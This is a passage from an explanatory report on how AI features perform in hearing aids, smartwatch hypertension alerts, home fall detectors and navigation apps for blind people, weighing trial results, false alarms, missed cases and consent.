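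Larger gains are possible in principle. *Hearing Smarter* cites laboratory networks that did not have to fit inside a hearing aid and that improved speech understanding by roughly 46 to 65 percentage points.

### Distortion and missing sounds

When a network turns down the wrong frequency bands, it degrades the voice. HearingTracker's editor found that the first Sphere aids could make a speaker sound "tinny or robotic" in very noisy places, and noticed less of this with EON. This is one person's impression, and Phonak paid for the editor's trip to the launch event.

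In *Perceptual Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Speech Enhancement for Hearing Aids*, Baig, Gusó and colleagues (2025) tested how much processing hearing-aid users want. They recorded speech in a simulated office, party and restaurant through hearing aids on a dummy head, then cleaned up the recordings with several networks on a computer. The "strong" networks tried to remove the noise and the room's echo, while the "mild" ones left some of the echo. Twenty hearing-aid users rated the results from 0 to 100 without knowing which was which.

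Among the networks that could work in real time, the mild one had a median rating of 72.5 and the strong one 35.5. Unprocessed sound scored 56, so the strong network was apparently worse than no processing. The aids' own conventional processing scored 65, which was not significantly different from the mild network's score. The test itself shows that people like to hear some of the room's sound, but Baig and colleagues also attribute the low ratings to overly aggressive noise suppression, which made voices sound unnatural. The paper lists no funder. Baig works for Microson, which belongs to the hearing-aid retailer Amplifon.

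Distortion could be especially harmful in Mandarin, where pitch changes the meaning of a word. The syllable "ma" means "mother" with a flat pitch and "hemp" with a rising one. In a trial led by Phonak's research centre in Shanghai, 19 Sphere wearers identified syllables on a nine-step scale from flat to rising. Phonak's *New research explores DNN denoising and Mandarin tone perception*, an account by one of the researchers, reports no significant difference for the group as a whole between having the network on and off.

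The individual results were more encouraging. In cafeteria noise at 0 dB, nine people could hear a clear boundary between the two tones with the network on or off, and eight more could hear it only with the network on. Nobody could hear it only with the network off. At −5 dB the network made no significant difference. So the network did not seem to damage these two tones, but the trial did not test Mandarin's other two tones or whole sentences.

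A network that works as intended can also remove sounds the wearer wants to hear. An alarm is not speech, so a network trained to output clean speech will tend to turn it down. A loud smoke alarm would probably still be audible, because the network reduces noise without silencing it, but a bicycle bell seems more at risk. None of these trials tested whether wearers still noticed such warnings. Folkeard and colleagues found that the network combined with directional microphones made people less aware of background noise, but they did not ask whether people wanted that.

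When more than one person is talking, Sphere's network has no information about whom the wearer wants to hear, so it may keep an irrelevant conversation at the next table. The directional microphones may also suppress the voice of a friend who speaks from behind. In Phonak's mannequin tests, the network's benefit was nearly the same from every direction, between 5.8 and 6.9 dB, but the testers had switched the directional microphones off for voices from the side and behind.

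### Who benefits, and what the wearer can notice

Nobody can yet predict who will benefit. In the Edge Mode trial, neither the degree of hearing loss nor the person's score without a hearing aid predicted the improvement. The researchers suspect the benefit depends on how each person's ears and brain process sound, which a standard hearing test does not measure.

The benefit also depends on the noise level. Vaisberg and colleagues cite laboratory measurements in which Sphere's noise program improved predicted understanding by 50 percent at 5 dB and 35 percent at 0 dB, but by less than 5 percent at −5 dB. The Mandarin results follow the same pattern. In the loudest places, where wearers need help most, there may be too little speech for the network to recover.

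Wearers can easily notice distortion. Someone who dislikes a metallic voice can switch to another program, or ask an audiologist to make the noise removal weaker or have it start less readily. A lack of benefit is harder to detect because people who expect an improvement may report one, so the Edge Mode trial used shams. The best check is to switch between programs in the same noisy room. This is fairly natural with Edge Mode, which the wearer turns on by hand. Sphere turns its network on automatically, and EON does so at lower noise levels than before. In one 30-minute lunchtime recording, EON spent about 20 percent more time in its loud-noise program than its predecessor.

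A missing sound is the hardest failure for a wearer to notice. A wearer who sees a friend's lips move may realise that the aid has suppressed the voice. But if the aid suppresses a cyclist's bell from behind, the wearer has no visual clue and so no reason to switch off the noise suppression.

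## A watch that warns of high blood pressure

In 2025 Apple added a feature to its watches that looks for signs of high blood pressure. After each 30-day period, the wearer either gets an alert or gets nothing. A missed alert is hard to notice because the wearer also gets nothing when the watch correctly finds no signs.

High blood pressure, or hypertension, affects more than 1.3 billion adults and can lead to heart attacks, strokes and kidney failure. It rarely causes symptoms, and about half the people who have it don't know. The usual test is an inflatable cuff around the upper arm, which can detect the condition only when someone uses it.

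### From pulse to alert

The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. Each heartbeat pushes more blood into the wrist, and the blood absorbs some of the light, so the signal traces a wave with every pulse. The shape of the wave depends partly on how the blood vessels respond to the beat, and years of high pressure tend to stiffen them. Apple's validation paper (2025) describes the method but does not explain which details of the wave matter most.

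The watch records 60 seconds of the pulse wave about every two hours, if its motion sensor shows the wearer is sitting still. A neural network reduces the recording to a set of numbers that describe the wave, and simpler models weight and add these numbers to produce a risk score. The software discards scores from sleep, averages the rest over each consecutive 30-day period and sends an alert if the average is above a fixed threshold. According to Innolitics, which summarises the American clearance file, the scoring runs on the watch and the averaging on the wearer's iPhone, so neither step needs a server.

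Averaging matters because a single score is unreliable. If the errors in 100 scores are independent, the typical error of their average is a tenth of a single score's. But averaging can't remove an error that recurs. If someone's pulse wave looks healthy despite high blood pressure, it will probably look healthy in most of the recordings.

The wearer never sees a blood pressure reading or how close the average came to the threshold. According to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, the alert advises measuring blood pressure at home for seven days and then consulting a doctor.

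Apple trained the system in two stages because pulse recordings are plentiful and matching cuff readings are scarce. It first trained the neural network on a large collection of recordings without blood pressure data, using self-supervised learning, in which a network trains on tasks built from the data itself. It then trained the simpler models to link the network's output to hypertension, using data from 3,216 people who had also measured their blood pressure at home. Apple tested the system during development on data from another 6,114 people, then froze the algorithm, so it does not learn from the watch's wearers.

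Apple set a high threshold to limit false alarms, which is the opposite of what Maffioli and Anyakora recommended for medicine scanners.

### Apple's validation study

Apple then ran a separate study of 2,229 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. For 30 days, participants measured their blood pressure with a cuff twice a day and wore the watch for at least 12 hours a day. Apple excluded 366 who had too little data or had seriously departed from the instructions, and sorted the other 1,863 by their average cuff reading, in millimetres of mercury. The first number in a reading is the pressure when the heart beats, and the second is the pressure between beats.

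| Average cuff reading | People | Alerted | Share alerted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (below 120 and below 80) | 970 | 46 | 4.7% |
| Elevated (120 to 129 and below 80) | 308 | 53 | 17.2% |
| Stage 1 hypertension (130 to 134, or 80 to 84) | 304 | 90 | 29.6% |
| Stage 2 hypertension (135 or more, or 85 or more) | 281 | 151 | 53.7% |

The watch alerted 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2 percent. It sent no alert to 1,179 of the 1,278 people without it, a specificity of 92.3 percent.

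The share of people alerted rises with each category, so the model is clearly detecting something related to blood pressure. More than half of the false alarms went to people with elevated pressure, who may still benefit from talking to their doctor. The misses are more worrying because they include 130 people with stage 2 hypertension, the more serious kind. Apple claims in its paper that the feature notifies "nearly half" of users with hypertension, which somewhat overstates the 41 percent it found.

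The watch was more likely to miss hypertension in people under 60 and in those with a body mass index below 30, though it also gave them fewer false alarms. After adjusting for age, weight and blood pressure, Apple found no clinically meaningful difference by sex, race or skin tone. The skin tone result is reassuring because the sensor might have worked poorly on dark skin.

These results apply to the version Apple tested. *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better* (Christoffel, 2026) reported in August that an upgrade was under regulatory review. The upgrade's error rates may differ. *Your Pixel Watch now flags your risk of hypertension and diabetes* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Google has added a rival feature, which shows blood pressure trends on recent Pixel Watches.

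### What an alert means for one person

To judge an alert, a wearer also needs the base rate, which is how common high blood pressure is among people like them. In February 2026 Cohen, Bress and colleagues, most of them at American universities, published an analysis in the medical journal JAMA that supplied this figure. They applied Apple's error rates to a national health survey of American adults from 2017 to 2020, and did not test any watches themselves. They counted only people who could use the feature, meaning those aged 22 or over who were not pregnant and did not know they had high blood pressure.

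HealthDay reported a positive predictive value of 69.1 percent in this population. The negative predictive value, the probability that a person who gets no alert does not have hypertension, was 79.0 percent. Together these figures imply a base rate of about 30 percent, so about 295 of every 1,000 eligible adults have hypertension without knowing it. The watch would alert 122 of them, along with 54 of the 705 people without hypertension. Of the 824 people who would get no alert, 173 would have hypertension.

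To find the probability for a particular group, it is easiest to use odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then becomes a single multiplication:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the result is among people with the condition than among people without it. The feature has one ratio for an alert and one for no alert:

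- Alert: sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.412 ÷ 0.077 = 5.35
- No alert: (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.588 ÷ 0.923 = 0.64

A likelihood ratio of 1 would mean that the result didn't change the odds of hypertension. An alert multiplies those odds by more than five, while the absence of one reduces them by only about a third. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) describes an alert as moderate evidence for hypertension and the absence of one as weak evidence against it.

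Among adults under 30, 14 percent have undiagnosed hypertension, so the odds before any result are 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or 0.163. An alert multiplies those odds by 5.35, to 0.87. Dividing 0.87 by one plus 0.87 gives a probability of 47 percent.

Among people aged 60 or over, the starting probability is 45 percent, or odds of 0.82. An alert raises the odds to 4.38, a probability of 81 percent. Without an alert, they fall to 0.52, which is still a probability of 34 percent.

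University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* (2026) gives the results for these and two other groups:

| Group | Before any result | After an alert | After no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 or over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

A 25-year-old who gets an alert has about a 50% chance of having hypertension, which is still a good reason to check with a blood pressure cuff. A 65-year-old who gets no alert is more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a 25-year-old who has never worn the watch.

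The figures for each group are less certain than they look, because the calculation uses the same two likelihood ratios for everyone. Apple's study found that the watch catches more cases and raises more false alarms among people aged 60 or over, so the true ratios must vary with age. The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* reports that Cohen and colleagues also caution that Apple's estimates may not fully capture how the device performs.

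### False reassurance

The main objection to the feature is that people who get no alert will assume they are healthy and put off seeing a doctor. Writers including researchers at Harvard's school of public health raise this concern in an editorial quoted by The Independent. They point out that a screening test should be good at ruling a disease out. The watch is poor at this, so they judge it unsuitable for large-scale screening.

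At least a few people do take the lack of an alert to mean they don't have high blood pressure. Cohen told Healthcare Brew (2026) that several patients had answered a diagnosis of hypertension with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!" This account covers only patients who were diagnosed, so it would leave out anyone who skipped the appointment because of the watch.

Apple tells users during set-up that not everyone with hypertension will get an alert. They read this once, but the watch keeps checking every month, and after a year without an alert a wearer might reasonably think of it as twelve negative tests. The twelve results are almost certainly not independent, because a pulse wave that misleads the model in March will probably do so again in April. If they were independent, a year without alerts would be excellent evidence against hypertension, since a watch that catches 41 percent of cases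 each month would miss the same person twelve times in a row less than once in 500. Apple's study covered a single 30-day period, so it can't show how strong the evidence from a year without alerts is.

A wearer may also get no alert because the watch has collected little data. Participants in the study were instructed to wear it for 12 hours a day. Someone who wears it only for exercise will rarely be sitting still when it tries to record.

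### Unneeded visits

False alarms can also accumulate over the months. The share of people without hypertension who get at least one false alert within a year is presumably higher than the 7.7 percent Apple measured in one month. It would be 62 percent if each month's result were independent, but the true share must be much lower, for the same reason as before.

In the Japanese study *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, 3,820 people with hypertension used a home monitor that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Over three months, 1,700 of them got at least one alert, but doctors who reviewed the recordings confirmed the condition in only 220.

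*An Apple (Watch) a Day*, published in Viterbi Conversations in Ethics, cites a 2020 case study in which heart-rhythm notifications led to repeated, fruitless visits to emergency rooms and doctors, and warns that blood pressure alerts could have the same effect. A case study can't show how often this happens.

A false blood pressure alert should usually be easy to resolve, because a week with a home cuff will settle most cases. That is an argument for lowering Apple's threshold, and Healthcare Brew similarly argues that finding hypertension matters more than avoiding false alerts. A village pharmacist whose scanner fails a medicine has no such second test. But each percentage point of specificity that Apple gave up would add about seven false alerts per 1,000 eligible wearers in the first month alone, and wearers who get several false alerts may start to ignore them.

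### The case for a partial detector

Defenders of the feature compare it with no test. Apple says the feature is not a screening test and works in the background for people who are not checking their blood pressure or seeing a doctor. Apple expects it to alert more than one million people with undiagnosed hypertension in its first year, according to RACGP, the Australian college of family doctors. At a sensitivity of 41 percent, about 1.4 million other wearers with undiagnosed hypertension would get no alert. The watch does not make those people worse off unless it changes what they do.

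So the dispute is mostly about behaviour. If half of the 122 people with correct alerts among the 1,000 adults would otherwise have gone untested, and all of them follow up, the watch produces 61 extra diagnoses. This gain would disappear if 61 of the 173 people the watch missed, or 35 percent, skipped a test they would otherwise have had. That seems a lot, but nobody has measured how many people with correct alerts would otherwise go untested or how many of those missed would skip a test, and the gain shrinks if many people ignore their alerts.

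The benefit and the harm also fall on different people. Someone who never sees a doctor has no test to skip, so they can only gain from an alert. But people who have a yearly check, which American guidelines recommend from the age of 40, gain at most a few months' warning and could miss a diagnosis by relying on the watch. The feature is therefore probably worthwhile for people who avoid doctors, and riskiest for older people who would otherwise keep their appointments. Bress, the JAMA paper's senior author, similarly welcomes anything that brings people in for a proper measurement but insists that the watch should not replace the cuff.

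### What people do after an alert

No published study appears to have followed Apple Watch wearers after an alert to count how many used a cuff, received a diagnosis or began treatment. The closest evidence comes from China, where Huawei sells a watch that can measure blood pressure. In *Accessibility and usage patterns of wearable devices among Chinese adults*, 10.5 percent of participants had received a risk alert, and those with more alerts measured their blood pressure more often. Participants with hypertension measured it less often after the seventh alert, possibly because of fatigue.

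The study did not compare similar people with and without alerts, so the alerts may not have caused the extra measurements. People who were already worried may have measured more often, giving the watch more chances to alert them. These users also had a blood pressure monitor on their wrist, whereas an Apple Watch wearer needs a separate cuff.

Bress's group plans to estimate how many American adults would get false alerts and how many would get no alert despite having high blood pressure, broken down by region, income and education. That will improve the estimates, but only a study of wearers could show how many skip a blood pressure test because their watch has not alerted them.

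## Home sensors that detect falls and changes in routine

A fall detector is a sensor, worn on the body or fixed in a room, that calls for help when someone falls. It has to determine within seconds whether someone has fallen, which may happen only once a year, whereas Apple's watch can average a month of recordings before it warns of high blood pressure.

Much of the danger of a fall comes from the wait for help. According to *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012), up to 47 percent of older people who fall without injury can't get up unaided. Half of those who lie on the floor for hours die within six months, even if the fall did not injure them. Many were presumably frail already, so this doesn't show how many lives faster help would save. A pendant with an alarm button can shorten the wait, but the person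 may be unconscious, and some people don't press the button even when they can.

### What each sensor measures

Products vary, but the usual arrangements are as follows.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where the model runs | What leaves the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, pendant or belt sensor | Acceleration of the body | On the device or a phone | An alert, often followed by a voice call |
| Radar | Distance and movement of whatever reflects its radio waves | In the sensor | An alert |
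| Depth or thermal camera | Position of the body, from distance or heat | In the sensor | An alert, sometimes with an image |
| Door, motion and bed sensors | When someone opens a door, enters a room or leaves the bed | Often on a server | A log of daily activity |

A wearable detector measures acceleration in three directions and combines them:

total acceleration = √(x² + y² + z²)

When someone sits still, the total acceleration measured by a worn sensor is 1 g, the strength of gravity. In a typical fall, it dips as the body drops, jumps on impact and returns to 1 g if the person lies still. One algorithm that Bagalà and colleagues tested registers a fall if the acceleration dips below 0.65 g and soon afterwards jumps above 2.8 g, the downward speed is high enough, and the body is then tilted by more than 60 degrees. Newer detectors replace these fixed rules with a model trained on recorded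 movements.

*Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies* explains that radar sensors send out radio waves and time the reflections. The system in *Real-Time Fall Detection in Indoor Environments Using FMCW Radar* runs two small neural networks on a low-power chip and raises an alert only if both detect a fall. It detected 13 of 14 test falls with no false alarms, but its developers have not yet tested it with older adults or in real homes.

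*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a depth camera, which measures how far away each point in the room is. The camera locates 18 points on the body, joins them into a skeleton and checks whether its movement looks like a fall. The model runs inside the sensor.

Activity sensors record simpler events. Community Care's *Government unveils plan to prevent risks to telecare users from digital switchover* (2025) gives the example of a motion sensor on a bed that detects wandering. Software can also compare each day's events with the person's past routine. If a man has opened his fridge before 9 a.m. on 29 of the last 30 days, a fridge still closed at noon is unusual. He may be ill, or he may be staying with his daughter. Testers often can't establish whether a change in routine mattered,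 so the sensitivity of these alerts is hard to measure meaningfully.

### From the fall to a person at the door

Suppose a woman who lives alone falls in her kitchen at night. Several things have to go right before anyone reaches her.

1. **The sensor records the fall.** A pendant on the bedside table records nothing. A camera or radar doesn't need wearing, but it covers a limited area.
2. **The model's score passes the threshold.** If it doesn't, the system takes no further action.
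3. **The countdown runs out.** Some systems give the user time to cancel. The robot dog in *From Companion to Guardian* (2026), a prototype, waits 60 seconds for the user to say "okay" or press a button. Dozing in a chair can start this countdown, so a heavy sleeper may set off a false alarm. A confused person might also cancel a real one.
4. **The call connects.** The alarm contacts a call centre over a landline or mobile network.
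5. **Someone comes.** If she doesn't answer the call handler, the handler contacts a relative, a paid responder or an ambulance. Whoever comes also has to be able to get in.

Britain's change from analogue to digital phone lines has shown how much the fourth step matters. About 2 million people there use telecare, which combines home alarms with call centres. Analogue lines carried enough electricity to power a basic phone in a power cut, but digital lines need a working router. The *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025), from the government's health and technology departments (DHSC and DSIT), says phone companies must give customers who depend on a landline at least one hour of backup for emergency calls. The rule does not cover telecare, because alarms don't dial the emergency number.

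In 2023 two people died when their alarms failed after the switch from analogue to digital phone lines. *Closing the Gaps*, a policy article from the British consumer group Which?, cites estimates that 2.3 to 5 percent of calls from analogue alarms fail on digital lines, but it gives no failure rates from before the switch for comparison. The last analogue lines close on 31 January 2027, and the telecare industry association TSA (2026) warned in July that significant numbers of analogue alarms were still in use.

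Alarms with their own mobile connection don't need the router, but only some mobile masts have backup power. In Partners in Care and Health's *Digital switchover* survey, 46 of the 63 councils that provided telecare used mobile-connected alarms.

Regular tests can find broken alarms before an emergency. When one British provider made automated calls asking users to test their equipment, 60 percent responded, and 23 percent of those reported a problem.

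Suppose, for illustration, that the woman wears her pendant 80 percent of the time, the detector catches 80 percent of falls, 97 percent of its calls connect, and someone reaches her after 95 percent of those calls. If the steps are independent, she gets help after 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 59 percent, of her falls. A better model would improve only the detection rate.

### Why staged falls mislead

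Most developers test their detectors on falls that volunteers stage in a laboratory. The volunteers are usually young and healthy, know they are about to fall, and land on a mat. Older people often fall more slowly, beside furniture or in a bathroom. They may grab a table, slide down a wall or land on their knees. Volunteers also tend to get up within seconds. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) gave thermal video to a general-purpose model, which classified several staged falls as deliberate because the volunteers got up so quickly.

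Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks*, measured how much this matters. They trained six models on 465 staged falls and tested them on 150 real ones, recorded with a sensor on the lower back. They scored each model by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV) and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV ÷ (sensitivity + PPV)

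Three of the models scored at least 0.95 on staged falls but 0.37 to 0.50 on real ones. Their alarms were usually right, but they missed most of the real falls. The worst model caught 95 percent of staged falls and 24 percent of real ones.

Aderinola and colleagues also built a simpler model with readable rules, which show the reason. When they trained it on staged falls, its 20 strongest signs of a fall all included an impact above 2.5 g. When they trained it on real falls, the strongest signs also included impacts between 1.8 and 2.5 g, which climbing stairs can produce. So a detector trained on staged falls tends to miss gentle falls, and one that catches them is more likely to mistake ordinary movement for a fall.

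Training on real falls helps a lot. The best four models trained this way scored between 0.80 and 0.83, and a few dozen real falls were enough to get close to that. But collecting 100 real falls takes roughly 100,000 days of monitoring, so developers use volunteers.

### Tests on real falls

In 2012, Bagalà and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of fall-detection algorithms on real falls. They ran 13 published algorithms on recordings of 29 falls, most of them by people with progressive supranuclear palsy, a brain disease that causes frequent falls. Developers had often reported 100 percent sensitivity on staged falls, but the average on the real falls was 57 percent, and the algorithms raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day. The algorithm with the best balance detected 83 percent of the falls and raised about 5 false alarms a day.

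These were simple algorithms, and later ones did better. In *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system*, a model trained on staged falls detected 8 of 10 real ones, with 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour. Its developers designed the staged falls to imitate the most common real ones, which may have helped, but a test on ten falls is very small.

The study by Kamo and colleagues is probably the most informative recent one, because it compared a working system with continuous video of real residents. They put depth cameras in the rooms of seven people at a Japanese care home for Parkinson's disease and related conditions, for 22 to 63 days each. Two researchers watched the recordings without knowing what the system or the staff had reported, and found 74 falls in view of the cameras.

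The system detected 39 of the falls, or 53 percent. After the first four residents, the developers updated the software to fix faults such as misplaced skeleton points. The updated version caught 23 of 34 falls among the remaining residents, or 68 percent. The improvement may be partly due to the change of residents, and with so few falls the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 83 percent.

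The sensor missed about a third of the 34 falls, a much worse result than laboratory tests suggest, but staff recorded only 10 of them. A sensor with this miss rate can still be much better than relying on staff to record falls.

Forty-two percent of the updated system's alerts were real falls, which implies about 32 false alarms in 145 days of monitoring, or 0.22 per resident per day. The share was that high only because these residents fell about once every four days. *Robots in Nursing Homes* gives an average of 1.7 falls a year per nursing home resident. At that rate, the same system would detect 1.15 falls per resident a year and raise 81 false alarms, so only about 1 alert in 70 would be real.

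There is less evidence from private homes. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a study in which wearable sensors, combined with beacons around the home, detected falls with a sensitivity of 92 percent and 0.65 false alarms a day. That is a good result, but the recordings contained only 270 seconds of falls.

### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms per day are more useful than specificity for judging a fall detector. A detector that makes one decision a minute makes 1,440 a day, so a specificity of 98 percent means about 29 false alarms a day. Many detectors decide more often. *MicroNAS* (2025) estimates that a detector designed for people with leg amputations, which caught 97 percent of laboratory falls, would raise 936 false alarms a day in ordinary use.

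Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms because falls are rare, just as a hypertension alert is less reliable in young people because fewer of them have hypertension. If someone falls once a year and their detector raises one false alarm a week, there are about 52 false alarms for each real fall, so an alert has a 1 in 53 chance of being real even if the detector catches every fall. A call centre with 10,000 such customers would receive about 1,425 false alarms and 27 real ones a day.

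Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more falls. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, measured this trade-off on recordings of real falls. With their best model, the results were:

| Threshold | Falls caught | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.35 |
| 0.36 | 84% | 0.68 |
| 0.19 | 89% | 1.68 |
| 0.07 | 94% | 3.41 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.36 roughly doubles the false alarms and catches another 9 or 10 of every 100 falls. The last reduction also doubles the false alarms but catches only 5 more of every 100. Each recording covered just the 20 minutes around a fall, so the hourly false alarm rates may not apply to a whole day, which includes sleep.

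As with the medicine scanner, the right alert threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A low threshold may be reasonable if the system first asks the user whether they are all right, but not if every alert sends a night nurse to check.

People who receive many false alarms have good reason to expect the next one to be false too. A daughter who has driven to her mother's house ten times for nothing may phone first the eleventh time, and later wait until morning. Staff may silence the receiver, and the wearer may leave the pendant in a drawer. Bagalà and colleagues report that monitoring services have rejected fall detectors mainly because of false alarms. Kamo and colleagues warn that false alarms could add to staff workload and reduce confidence in the system. They did not time staff responses, so their study can't show at what rate of false alarms people begin to ignore alerts.

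### Whether monitoring improves lives

The largest trial described here found little benefit. In *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 495 people with dementia in England to receive either whatever devices an assessment recommended, such as monitors, detectors and reminders, or at most smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

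People with the full set of devices entered care homes at 0.84 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for how well each person managed daily tasks at the start. The confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.12, so the devices may have helped somewhat or not at all. Health and social care costs did not differ significantly. *The impact of assistive technology on burden and psychological well-being* reports no significant difference in carers' burden, anxiety or depression over the first six months.

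The trial is weaker evidence against fall detectors than it looks. Many people did not receive the devices their assessment had recommended, only 38 percent of the installed devices were for safety, and people in the comparison group could also have pendant alarms. Recruitment ended in 2016, before many current sensors existed.

Studies in hospitals and care homes have examined whether detectors reduce falls. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a systematic review, concludes that the evidence does not confirm a reduction in falls or injuries. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention*, six monitored patients and four unmonitored patients were seriously injured in falls, a difference that chance could easily explain.

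A device that detects a fall after it has happened can't prevent that fall. Its most direct benefit would be less time on the floor, and perhaps fewer hospital admissions as a result. The study by Kamo and colleagues and both of Aderinola's studies measured how often a system detects a fall, but not how much sooner someone arrives.

### Who agrees to be monitored

Relatives often want monitoring more than the person being monitored does. They have a strong case if the alternative is a care home, where strangers would watch the person far more closely. But the older person gives up privacy to reassure the relative. The sensors can show a son when his mother goes to bed, how often she uses the bathroom and whether anyone visited, even if she would not have chosen to tell him.

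Dementia makes consent harder. Someone may agree to a sensor and later forget it is there, or be unable to understand what it records. In England and Wales, the law presumes that adults can make their own decisions unless an assessment shows otherwise, and this ability is assessed separately for each decision. A relative can't consent on someone's behalf without legal authority. If the person can't decide, whoever decides for them must act in their best interests and consider less restrictive options, which might mean choosing a pendant or a bed sensor over a camera.

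The research gives limited guidance for the people most affected. Kamo and colleagues excluded anyone with severe dementia or unable to give informed consent. Howard and colleagues studied people with dementia and found that those with the full set of devices rated their own quality of life lower after one and two years than the comparison group did. Carers' ratings did not show this difference. The change in participants' own ratings since the start of the trial did not differ significantly between the groups, so the devices may not have caused the lower ratings. Even so, the disagreement between participants and carers is a reason not to rely on a relative's view of how someone feels about being monitored.

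A pendant doesn't work unless it is worn, but taking it off is also the easiest way to refuse monitoring. A person with dementia who keeps removing one may have forgotten what it is for or may dislike it. Ceiling sensors work without being worn, which also means that a person can't refuse monitoring by taking them off, so they require clearer consent than a pendant does.

Makers often present on-device processing as the answer to privacy concerns because it keeps images off a company's servers. *Non-Contact Fall Detection System Using 4D Imaging Radar for Elderly Safety* makes a similar privacy argument for radar, which captures no identifying picture. The paper also lists radar's ability to detect movement and posture through walls as an advantage, but this means a sensor might pick up someone in the next room who never agreed to be monitored.

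Running the model locally also doesn't prevent anyone from recording. The care-home cameras in Japan analysed their images inside the sensor, but researchers still kept more than 6,000 hours of footage, with the residents' consent, to count the falls and improve the software. Even a small alert or activity log reveals something. A woman might be happy for a call centre to learn that she has fallen, but not for her daughter to learn what time she got up. On-device processing can't solve that problem, because her daughter is the one receiving the alerts.

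## Phone apps for blind people: a walking guide and an image describer

Blind people use phone apps to find their way on foot and to learn what is in front of them. Mobilio, a walking guide from Harvard University, is a narrow system that runs entirely on the phone. Be My AI, an image describer, sends the user's photo over the internet to a general-purpose model, which will try to answer almost any question about the photo. If Mobilio steers users towards a wall, they will usually find it with their cane, but if Be My AI misreads the dose on a medicine label, they may never find out.

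About 43 million people are blind, according to a World Health Organization figure cited in the survey *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026). For most of history, only two aids were widely used, the white cane and the guide dog. A cane is cheap and reliable, but it detects only what is near the ground, so it misses overhanging branches and signs. A guide dog steers its owner around obstacles, but one major school spends about $60,000 to breed, raise and train each dog. Neither aid can read a street sign or plan a new route.

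### How Mobilio finds the path

Mobilio's developers, Raymond Liu and Patrick Slade, first surveyed more than 100 people with blindness or low vision. The respondents wanted reliable directions, continuous guidance along the pavement and help avoiding obstacles, according to Harvard SEAS's *A Smartphone Navigation App for People with Blindness and Low Vision*. Ordinary map apps give only directions, and their GPS position can be off by several metres.

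Pundlik, Shivshanker and colleagues (2023), in *Field evaluation of a mobile app*, compared how close two apps brought blind and visually impaired travellers to bus stops. Google Maps left them 7 metres from the stop on average, while All_Aboard, which recognises bus-stop signs through the phone's camera, left them 1.8 metres away. A sighted person can see the stop from 7 metres away, but a blind person who waits there may miss the bus.

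Mobilio also uses the camera to make up for the weakness of GPS. The user wears the phone on straps across the chest, so the camera faces forward and both hands stay free. A neural network divides each camera image into regions, a technique called semantic segmentation. For every pixel, it scores each type of surface, such as pavement, crosswalk or road, and the software assigns the pixel the type with the highest score. The pixels marked as pavement or crosswalk show where the person can walk.

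Most public street images were taken from cars. The pavement is a strip at the side of these images, but it fills much of the foreground when the camera is at a pedestrian's chest. Standard models therefore often mislabel the surfaces that matter to pedestrians, so Liu trained Mobilio's network on images from a pedestrian's viewpoint. Fall detectors work better after training on real falls than on staged ones for much the same reason.

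#### Combining the sensors

Mobilio combines data from the phone's camera, GPS, motion sensors and, on some phones, lidar, a process called sensor fusion. The camera shows the next stretch of pavement but not the route to the destination. GPS gives a rough position on the map, the motion sensors track how the person moves and turns, and lidar measures distances with laser light.

A common method gives more weight to the more reliable sensor. If two sensors with independent errors estimate the same position as x₁ and x₂, and their typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, then

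combined estimate = (x₁ ÷ σ₁² + x₂ ÷ σ₂²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₁² + 1 ÷ σ₂²)

Suppose GPS places a walker 4 metres left of the middle of the pavement, with a typical error of 5 metres. The camera places her 0.5 metres to the right of the middle, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. The camera's estimate gets 100 times the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.46 metres to the right. If a parked van then blocks the camera's view, its typical error grows and the other sensors get more weight. Mobilio's algorithm may be more elaborate, but any such method has to set how much weight each sensor gets at each moment.

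#### Beeps that adapt to the walker

Mobilio guides the walker with beeps through open-ear headphones. The direction a beep seems to come from shows which way to steer. Blind travellers also listen to traffic and echoes. Zandi and colleagues warn that a constant stream of audio messages can overload their hearing and make them navigate worse. A beep is shorter than a spoken instruction, though continuous beeping must still take some attention.

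Given the same beep, one walker may turn too sharply and another too late. Mobilio measures how accurately each person follows the beeps as they walk, and adjusts the cues and their pitch to suit them. The task stays narrow, but the settings differ from user to user, so testing one person's settings is a poor guide to how well another's will work.

### The test with 14 people

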